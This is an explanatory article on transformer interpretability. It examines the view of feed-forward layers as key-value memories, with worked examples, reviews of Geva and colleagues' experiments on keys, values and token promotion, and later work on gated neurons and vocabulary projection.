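# Transformer feed-forward layers as key-value memories, and algorithms as an alternative unit of explanation

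## Transformer layers and what it means to explain one

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, until its predictions fit a large body of text. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network uses to make predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those rules from the weights and the vectors the network computes along the way.

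Researchers agree on the arithmetic inside a transformer but disagree about what the units of an explanation should be, especially for the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Some researchers treat a feed-forward layer as a memory of key-value pairs. Others look for algorithms that several parts of the network carry out together.

### One position through a block

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". An embedding matrix turns the last token, "in", into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this point the vector contains no information about the Colosseum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a transformer with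 no layers could only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. The stream then passes through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer), and each layer adds its output to the stream:

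$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FF}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, one head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at each position $j$. (These keys are unrelated to the keys of a feed-forward layer.) The weights determine how much the head draws from each position, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves. A head at "in" that puts a large weight on "Colosseum" can bring information about the landmark into the last position. Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions.

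The feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}},$$

where $f$ is a non-linearity such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. It applies the same two matrices at every position and takes in only the vector at that position. This leaves two routes to "Rome". Either attention first brings the Colosseum to the last position and a feed-forward layer there supplies the city, or a feed-forward layer supplies the city at the Colosseum's own position and attention carries it over afterwards. The architecture allows both, so only experiments can tell which one a given model uses.

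After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear and the stream is a sum, the logit for "Rome" is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each feed-forward layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) spells out this decomposition. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates the sum a little, and most analyses hold the scale fixed for a given input. The terms measure only direct contributions, so a head that adds nothing to "Rome" directly may still matter a great deal because a later layer uses its output.

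### Two-thirds of the weights

In the usual layout, an attention layer has four $d \times d$ matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs, counting all heads together, for a total of $4d^2$ parameters. The feed-forward layer has an inner width of $4d$, so $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ have $4d^2$ parameters each, or $8d^2$ in total. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer model with $d = 1024$. At that width, each layer has about 4.2 million attention parameters and 8.4 million feed-forward parameters.

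Geva and colleagues used this split to argue that the field had its priorities wrong, since a large literature dealt with attention while the role of feed-forward layers, which hold the other two-thirds of the weights, remained "under-explored". Feed-forward layers were also neglected because they were hard to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they analyzed in 2021, admitted to having had much less success with them, and called the gap a major weakness. An explanation that leaves out two-thirds of a transformer's weights is hardly complete, even though some of those weights may be redundant and the layers may therefore contribute less than their size suggests.

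The ratio applies to the classic design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the variants that newer models use. Llama 3 lets groups of attention heads share keys and values, which shrinks attention, and gates its feed-forward layers, which adds a third matrix. DeepSeek-V3 has many alternative feed-forward blocks per layer, which shifts the ratio further towards feed-forward layers, and sends each token through a few of them.

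### Neurons, features, superposition and circuits

A neuron in a transformer is one of the numbers that come out of the non-linearity in a feed-forward layer. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron, which takes a large value whenever the current token is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Neurons are natural candidates for explanation because the non-linearity acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such preferred coordinates. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same model, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

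A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a property of the input. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'", from which a later part of the network could produce the feature "is in Paris". The feature's strength is the projection of the activation vector onto that direction. The direction may or may not coincide with a single neuron.

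Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is one reason it might not. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored additional features, with some interference between them.

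A two-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Suppose five feature directions of length one are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is on, the read-out is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their read-outs are each 0.19 and become zero after the same step. Feature 2 is off, but it lies between them, so its read-out is 0.62 and stays positive. The scheme therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

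The same crowding in a layer's neurons would make single neurons respond to several unrelated features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and find them throughout language models. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Heimersheim and Nanda made up a small one for teaching, in which the model must complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize".

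### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is real by interfering with it. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average over a dataset, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour gets worse, the component contributed something necessary on those inputs, but this doesn't show what it contributed. For example, the activations behind "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation destroys all of this information at once. Ablation can also put later layers into states that never occur in normal use, so that some of the damage comes from the method.

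Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output on a different prompt. The experiment isolates whatever distinguishes the two landmarks if the activations come from "The Louvre is in", and the language if they come from the Italian version of the sentence. Patching shows nothing about machinery that both prompts use in the same way, or about prompts outside the set that the researcher picked.

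Patching can also run in two directions. "Noising" puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the intact one, which tests whether a component is necessary. "Denoising" puts activations from the intact prompt into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient. In the Nobel circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't restore the answer while "Peace" is still missing. Someone who ran only the denoising experiment would wrongly conclude that a single neuron completes the phrase.

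Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one changes little, so both look dispensable. Real models have "backup" heads that become active when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation showed less than a third of the original component's effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that in an idealised model, patching any one of several redundant components flips the decision, although ablating any single one does not. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

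### Stored pairs or algorithms

These tools work on pieces of any kind. They do not settle whether an explanation should consist of stored pairs or of algorithms.

When feed-forward layers are interpreted as key-value memories, each neuron stores a key and a value. The key is the neuron's input weights, which respond to a pattern in the text. The value is its output weights, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. Explaining a prediction then means identifying which key-value pairs were active and what each of them added.

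An algorithmic explanation identifies a procedure that several components carry out in steps and that works for inputs the network never saw in training. The best-studied examples are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying, and a trigonometric method for addition modulo a fixed number.

Both readings can be true of the same network, since an algorithm may include a lookup step. The dispute is over which pieces explain the network's behaviour, and settling it requires a standard that favours neither side in advance. An explanation can be judged by four tests: how much of the behaviour its pieces cover, whether interventions on those pieces have the predicted effects, whether it is shorter than a list of inputs and outputs, and whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose a longer scheme with much the same core. They add stability, meaning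 that a finding should hold when the random seed changes or the prompt is paraphrased, and they do not list brevity as a separate criterion.

Coverage is the easiest to state and to inflate. Barez and colleagues measure it as the share of prompts on which intervening on the pieces changes the output by more than a set threshold, and researchers have to choose both the prompts and the threshold. They report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Even figures like this can overstate coverage, because some heads push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves those heads out can seem to recover all of the model's performance with only half of the parts that produce it.

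To support an explanation, an intervention must produce the specific change the explanation predicts, not just damage the output. If the explanation of the Nobel circuit is right, replacing "Nobel" with another word in the head's output alone should lower the logit of "Prize" and leave unrelated completions unchanged. Whether a circuit passes depends partly on the procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices in every such experiment, including which token positions to ablate, what replacement values to use, and whether to remove the circuit or everything around it. Earlier studies combined these choices in many different ways, so their scores are hard to compare.

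Brevity matters because a complete table of inputs and outputs would pass the coverage test but explain nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Counting components is only a rough guide, though, since one polysemantic neuron may take a page to describe. Some behaviours can also be explained more briefly than others. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and the school method of carrying digits replaces it with a few lines. But no rule yields "Paris" from "France". The shortest explanation of such facts may be a list, so it would be unfair to mark a memory down for being a list.

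An explanation can fail most clearly on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string fit two rules equally well: that opening and closing brackets are equal in number, or that they nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but does not nest. Most models followed one rule or the other, and a small group used only the first symbol. Li and colleagues could predict which models would follow the nesting rule from attention patterns recorded only on strings like those in training.

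Ablations showed that some of the heads whose patterns predicted the nesting rule worked against it. Their patterns reflected what the model had learned, but predicting the rule well did not show that the heads carried it out. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that causal mechanisms can be good predictors. It identifies the mechanism a language model uses on familiar inputs, checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on unfamiliar ones, and predicts from this whether the answer will be correct. Tests of prediction and tests of causation therefore often agree, but passing one does not make the other unnecessary.

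*Position* (2026) recommends choosing new inputs on which the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail, such as the unbalanced bracket strings in the case of counting. This remains hard for large models, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge. A mathematical proof would be stronger than any sample of new inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions proofs of accuracy bounds for a single-layer transformer trained on a synthetic task, and notes that even those were very difficult.

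## The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The memory reading begins with a change of notation. Write $K^\top$ for the first matrix of a feed-forward layer and $V$ for the second, and leave out the bias terms:

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V .$$

Let $k_i$ be row $i$ of $K$ and $v_i$ row $i$ of $V$. Both have as many entries as the residual stream. The product $xK^\top$ is then the list of dot products $x\cdot k_1$, $x\cdot k_2$ and so on. The non-linearity $f$ acts on each entry separately, and multiplying the result by $V$ adds up the rows of $V$, each scaled by its own entry. So

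$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

for a layer with $d_m$ neurons. Each neuron is one memory cell, with key $k_i$, value $v_i$ and memory coefficient $m_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$, the number that scales the value. The biases change little. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compares these cells with features found by separately trained networks, keeps them in the formula: one number per cell shifts the point at which the cell starts to fire, and one extra vector goes into the output whatever the input is.

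The name comes from an older kind of network. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) describes a model that stores a set of inputs as pairs of vectors. The model takes the inner product of a query with the first vector of every pair, turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, and returns the average of the second vectors, weighted by the probabilities. In the notation above,

$$\text{MN}(x) = \text{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{x\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{x\cdot k_j}} .$$

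Geva and colleagues called the two formulas almost identical because only the non-linearity differs. The 2015 model uses softmax, whose coefficients are positive and sum to one, so a strong match at one cell lowers the coefficient of every other cell. A feed-forward layer uses ReLU, which computes each coefficient independently, so many can be large at once, and the layer adds nothing if no key matches. The 2015 model also builds its key-value pairs from its inputs, while a feed-forward layer's pairs are weights that stay fixed after training.

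Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the comparison back to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, built a model based on it. They replaced the ReLU with a softmax, dropped the biases, and moved the resulting key-value pairs into the attention layer, where each head attended jointly to them and the context tokens. Without any feed-forward layers, the model performed about as well as ordinary transformers on standard language-modelling benchmarks. This shows that a memory can replace a feed-forward layer but, as Geva and colleagues pointed out, reveals little about what the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer store.

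### Three cells and three tokens

A layer with two dimensions and three cells is small enough to compute by hand. Let the input be $x = (2, 1)$ and let $f$ be ReLU. The vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding directions $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (0.8, 0.8)$. A token's score for a given vector is the dot product of the token's direction with that vector.

| Cell | Key | $x\cdot k$ | Coefficient | Value | Contribution | Token the value favours |
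|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | A |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | B |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | A |

The layer's output is the sum of the contributions, $(2, 2)$. It gives A and B a score of 2 each and C a score of 3.2, so C scores highest, although it ranks second for each of the three values. The first value, for example, gives 1 to A, 0.8 to C and 0 to B. Someone who listed only the top-scoring token of each active cell would therefore predict A or B instead of C.

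With a softmax in place of the ReLU, the coefficients become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The third cell contributes a little even though its key points away from the input. The output is about $(0.81, 0.52)$, and C still ranks first. But if the input vector is three times as long, the softmax puts 95% of the weight on the first cell and A ranks first, whereas the ReLU layer returns $(6, 6)$ and the order of the tokens stays the same.

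### What the formula leaves open

The formula holds for any network with two weight matrices and a non-linearity between them, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence that a trained layer stores anything a person would recognise.

Irie and colleagues show how cheap such identities are. Gradient descent changes a linear layer by adding, for each training input $x_t$, the outer product of an error signal $e_t$ with that input. The trained matrix is therefore $W_0 + \sum_t e_t \otimes x_t$, where $W_0$ is the matrix before training, and applying it to a new input $x$ gives

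$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_t (x_t\cdot x)\, e_t .$$

This decomposition of the weight matrix is also a key-value memory, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. The mathematics goes back to the 1960s. Irie and colleagues add that the representation is not unique, because other decompositions of the same matrix give other key-value pairs.

A feed-forward layer without its non-linearity would have the same problem. For any invertible matrix $R$, the product $K^\top V$ equals $(K^\top R)(R^{-1}V)$, so infinitely many sets of keys and values would describe the same layer. The ReLU rules out most of these alternatives. Reordering the cells, or doubling a key and halving its value, still leaves the function unchanged, but mixing two keys changes it. The ReLU therefore singles out these particular key-value pairs, but it doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful.

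Two claims about trained language models need evidence. The first is that keys respond to patterns in text that people can recognise, and the second is that the matching values favour the tokens likely to follow those patterns.

### Cells with a gate

Most current models use a layer with three matrices instead of two. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions, of which SwiGLU became the most common. Written cell by cell, it computes

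$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i \text{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)\; v_i, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Each cell now reads the input through two vectors, a gate vector $g_i$ and a second input vector $u_i$, and multiplies the results. To keep the parameter count the same, Shazeer cut the number of cells per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. After the full training run, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.636, against 1.677 for the ReLU version. He offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

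A gated layer still outputs a sum over cells, and *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that the description as a key-value memory remains common. But a cell's coefficient no longer depends only on how well the input matches one key. For example, if a cell has gate vector $(1, 0)$ and second input vector $(0, 1)$, the input $(2, 1)$ gives a coefficient of $\text{Swish}(2) \times 1 = 1.76$. The input $(2, -1)$ gives $-1.76$, so the layer subtracts the value instead of adding it. A weakly negative gate also gives a small nonzero coefficient, such as $-0.27$ for $(-1, 1)$, because Swish dips below zero before it flattens out. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress both effects in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A list of the tokens that a value favours is therefore an incomplete description of the value in a gated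 model, because on some inputs the layer lowers the scores of those tokens.

It is unclear which of the two input vectors should count as the key. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats the second input vector as the key, while other researchers analyse the gate vector because its activation is mostly positive. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two input vectors are nearly at right angles to each other but seem to represent the same concept, and called this "double checking".

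### What the keys detect

The model that Geva and colleagues studied predates this change and uses plain ReLU layers. It has 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. Each of its 16 layers has 4,096 cells, for a total of 65,536. Geva and colleagues randomly sampled 10 cells from each layer, 160 in all, and examined what activated their keys.

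The researchers split the training text into sentences and every sentence into its prefixes, so that "I love dogs" yields "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each sampled key, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix in the training set and kept the 25 with the highest values. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students described each pattern and classified it as shallow, such as a repeated word or phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

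The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 upwards. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", a pattern that combines a word with a topic. A key in layer 13 responded to an unfinished range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes.

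The paper lists all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5, and 21 of them end in the word "press". In some it means pushing a button, in others it means journalists, and in one it is part of the name of a wrestling move. The students also marked a second pattern, text about the press or news, in four prefixes, so the key seems to track the word far more than a meaning. Three prefixes fit neither pattern.

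Geva and colleagues checked the division between lower and upper layers without human judges. For each of 1,600 keys, they took the top 50 prefixes, deleted one token at a time, and measured how much the key's coefficient changed. Deleting the last token changed it more than deleting the first, as expected if keys match the end of a phrase. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which fits keys that respond to a topic spread over the sentence.

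Geva and colleagues correctly argued that three similar prefixes among 25 would be unlikely if the sentences were drawn at random, but they did not run the harder comparison of using random directions in place of keys. Prefixes that end in the same word tend to have similar vectors in the lower layers, so a random direction might also collect prefixes that look alike. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the patterns show about the keys themselves. In addition, only one student judged each key.

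The top 25 prefixes are also a tiny part of what a cell responds to. A typical input activates 10–50% of the cells in a layer of this model, so an average cell must be active on millions of prefixes in the training text, usually much more weakly than on its top 25. The experiment describes the strongest responses well but does not establish what triggers the ordinary ones. *MemoryLLM* also objects that keys act on internal vectors that are hard to interpret and shift with context, and that finding trigger prefixes by hand takes a great deal of work.

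### What the values hold

The unembedding $E$ and a softmax turn a value into token probabilities, just as they do with the final state of the stream:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(v_i E) .$$

The probabilities mean little, because the layer scales the value by a coefficient that depends on the input. The ranking of the tokens is the same for every positive coefficient, so Geva and colleagues mainly used the ranking.

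If each cell stores a pattern with its continuation, the top token of its value should match the next token in text that activates its key. For every cell, Geva and colleagues took the prefix with the highest coefficient and compared the token that followed it in the training text with the value's top token. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%. Picking tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary of about 268,000 would give a rate of 0.0004%.

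The 3.5% match rate is thousands of times higher than chance, but 96 or 97 cells in every hundred still failed the test. Some failures are unsurprising, since the test demands the exact word and uses one prefix per cell. The chance figure of 0.0004% is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that all words are equally common. In English, "the" alone makes up roughly one word in twenty, so values that favoured common words would score well above chance without any connection to their keys. Shuffling the keys and values within a layer would have been a better baseline. The rank of the correct next word, which also improved towards the upper layers, is more informative than the top-token match because it uses the whole list.

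The best examples look like stored phrases, as they should under the memory interpretation. One value in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 prefixes, including "owing in large". A value in layer 16 has "line" as its top token, which was the next word in 84% of its key's top 50 prefixes, including "one ship of the". Geva and colleagues also selected the 100 values that put the highest probability on their top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these, the top token followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes, so more than half had no match even though they were the most sharply peaked values in the network.

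### From cells to a prediction

The toy example suggested that a layer's prediction may differ from the predictions of its cells. Geva and colleagues measured how often this happens in 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set. The typical input activated roughly 400 to 2,000 cells per layer. In every layer, for at least 68% of the inputs, the top token in the layer's summed output was not the top token of any of its 4,096 cells.

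Most predictions therefore come from summing the outputs of several cells. When a cell did agree with the layer, 60% of the predicted tokens were common words such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the inputs had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggested that the model may store very common patterns in individual cells, so it doesn't need to combine cells to predict them. For other predictions, there is usually no single responsible cell to look up.

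Outputs also combine across layers, since each layer adds its output to a residual stream that already has a top-scoring token. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the stream at each depth and found that in roughly a third of cases the top token in the bottom few layers already matched the model's final prediction. That share grew quickly from layer 10. In most cases, a feed-forward layer's top token differed from the stream's, and adding the layer's output left the stream's top token unchanged. When the stream's top token did change, it usually changed to a third token, a compromise between the two, and rarely to the layer's own top token.

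This result led to the conjecture that the feed-forward layer may work as a "veto", pushing down the current top prediction so that probability moves to another candidate. Geva and colleagues inspected 100 changes of prediction in the last layer. In 66, the new word was unrelated to the old one, as from "people" to "same", and in 34 it was related, as from "gastric" to "stomach". These examples fit a veto, but they do not show whether the old prediction was pushed down or the new one was pushed up.

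### Concepts that values promote

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) revisited what values contain and how they change the prediction. They no longer required a value to predict the next word, and asked whether its top tokens have something in common.

Annotators looked for patterns shared by at least four of each value's 30 highest-scoring tokens. The sample included 160 values from the same 16-layer Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. This time the experiment had a control, which used random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

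| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Real values | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 16-layer Wikipedia model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 37% | 16% |

The control shows how readily people find patterns in lists of words, but the kind of pattern also matters. The annotators had a separate category for names, which make up a large part of the Wikipedia model's vocabulary. They found no semantic or grammatical concepts in that model's random vectors. In GPT-2, semantic concepts covered 24.9% of the tokens for real values and 4% for random ones. One GPT-2 value favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favoured relative words such as "which", "whose" and "whom".

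Readable concepts appeared in all layers, although their share varied. The first study had found no link between lower-layer values and the next word. The two results are compatible if an early value can promote a group of related tokens that doesn't include the next word. The annotators also found complete layer outputs harder to read than single values. Excluding common words and punctuation, concepts covered only 19.7% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. That supports splitting the output into cells, but the prediction depends on the complete output, which is harder to read than the single values.

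To see how a value changes the prediction, consider what happens when the layer adds $m_i v_i$ to a stream $x$. If $e_w$ is the direction of token $w$ in the unembedding, then

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; e^{\,e_w\cdot x}\; e^{\,m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)} .$$

Each cell multiplies the weight of every token $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$, where the coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input and $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the model's parameters. A positive exponent makes the token more likely relative to the others, and a negative one makes it less likely.

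Because probabilities sum to one, a token's probability can fall even if nothing lowers its score. Suppose "cow" scores 5.0 and "dog" scores 4.5, and the layer adds 1 to the score of "dog" alone. "Dog" now leads by 5.5 to 5.0, and if these were the only two tokens, the probability of "cow" would fall from 62% to 38%. A veto would instead lower the score of "cow" and leave the score of "dog" unchanged. "Dog" becomes the leading token in both cases, but the cells contribute different scores.

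Geva and colleagues in 2022 used this difference to test the conjecture. They ran 2,000 examples through the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and looked at the ten largest contributions in the layer at which a token changed rank. In GPT-2, tokens that rose to the top and stayed there received an average score of 1.3 from these ten cells, with a maximum of 8.5 and a minimum of −4.9. Tokens that lost the top place received 0.1 on average, with a maximum of 4.0 and a minimum of −3.6. The Wikipedia model showed the same asymmetry on a smaller scale. On average, the ten cells barely changed the losing token's score, and other tokens overtook it. Geva and colleagues concluded that the layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

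The minimum scores show that some cells push the losing token down strongly, while others push it up about as strongly. The result rules out a net veto by the ten largest contributions in a typical case, but individual cells can still lower a token's score. The last few layers of both models were an exception, as the dominant cells there often pushed the leading token down strongly. Geva and colleagues traced these extreme scores to a small group of values, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2 and 1.1% in the Wikipedia model, that promote either very rare or very common tokens. These cells were active mostly on very short inputs or when the next token was obvious.

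An intervention gave more direct support for promotion. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 value vectors whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at a high number. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Predictions became somewhat worse overall, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. The ten vectors were about 0.01% of the model's total, and the effect was in the direction their top tokens suggested. The experiment doesn't show that these vectors control toxicity in normal use, because it held their coefficients at a level they might rarely reach.

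### Promotion and mixed values in newer models

GPT-2 has no gates, so its coefficients are almost never far below zero. A gated cell can add or subtract the same value, so the balance between promotion and elimination may be different in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze looked for signs of this in the weights of 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. For each neuron, they compared the direction it reads with the direction it writes. A neuron strengthens what it detects if the two directions are similar ("enrichment") and removes it if they are opposite ("depletion"). In all 12 models, the early and middle layers tended towards enrichment and the later ones towards depletion.

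A late layer that detects a likely next token and writes its opposite comes close to the old idea of a veto. But the comparison uses only weights, so it doesn't show how often these neurons fire or how much they change the output. The direction a neuron removes also need not be a token's direction. For now, promotion is well supported for most layers of two small, ungated models, but it would be unwise to assume it for the last layers of current models.

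Most neurons mix several concepts, so the idea that one value holds one concept has also needed correction. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these concepts using the weights alone. Their method relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and most have scores near the average. Neurons already known to encode a single concept have high kurtosis. The method turns a neuron's weight vector slightly to raise the kurtosis of its projection onto the vocabulary, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times per vector. Each resulting direction is called a "vocabulary channel".

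Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on the input side of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each channel, a language model wrote some texts that matched the channel's description and some that did not. The channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly. In Llama, 71% of the channels passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In the two Gemma layers, 46% and 47% passed. Random baselines passed 17–25% of the time. Projection onto the vocabulary therefore still reveals real structure in gated models, but a neuron in these models often combines several readable parts. There is a separate dispute about what the basic unit of the memory should be, if it isn't the neuron.

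### Why early values read poorly

Projecting a value onto the vocabulary assumes that the layer writes in the same directions that the unembedding reads. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naïve in their first study. It is safest in the last layer, whose output goes almost straight to the unembedding. An early layer's output passes through many more layers first, and those layers can use information that corresponds to no token, such as the feature that marks the last token of "Eiffel Tower".

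Geva and colleagues suspected that the lower layers work in a different space from the upper ones. They added that feed-forward layers alone could not explain this. A model that only looked up values and added them together would naturally use a single shared space, so the difference probably involves the attention layers in between. Avrahamy and colleagues later worked around the problem by restricting their main tests in Llama to the middle and late layers. In Gemma they could include layer 4, because that model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes the projection meaningful for early weights that read the input.

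In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, a single-author preprint from August, Oskin (2026) measured how far each layer's output is from the final prediction in models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, 125 million parameters). Oskin took the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, passed it through the final normalisation and the unembedding to get a score for every token, and computed the angle between these scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° would mean that the layer's contribution ranks the tokens as the final logits do, and 90° would mean that the two have nothing in common.

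The angle was about 85° through most of the network, then fell to about 55° over the last four layers. This agrees with the first study by Geva and colleagues, in which values began to match the next word only from layer 11 of 16. The agreement is more convincing because the studies used different models, training data and measures.

Oskin warns that an angle near 90° is easy to over-interpret, because two unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. He describes the early contributions as lying in directions that the unembedding discards, but the angle alone does not establish this. A contribution that raised the scores of "coffee", "tea" and "soda" in a sentence whose next word is "with" would also come out near 90°, even though a person could easily interpret it. So the measurement explains why early values fail to predict the next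 word, and it is compatible with the concepts that annotators found in early layers in 2022.

Oskin attributes this to attention, which averages vectors from different positions. If these vectors carried predictions, averaging would mix the prediction at one position with those at others. To test this, he took the vectors that attention moves between positions and rotated them 10° towards the output direction. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. Without averaging, when each position kept its own rotated vector, the two rotations did about equal damage. Feed-forward layers don't average vectors across positions, so they need a different explanation. Oskin's is less direct. He argues that they write in directions other than the output direction because the information they read and add to is already there.

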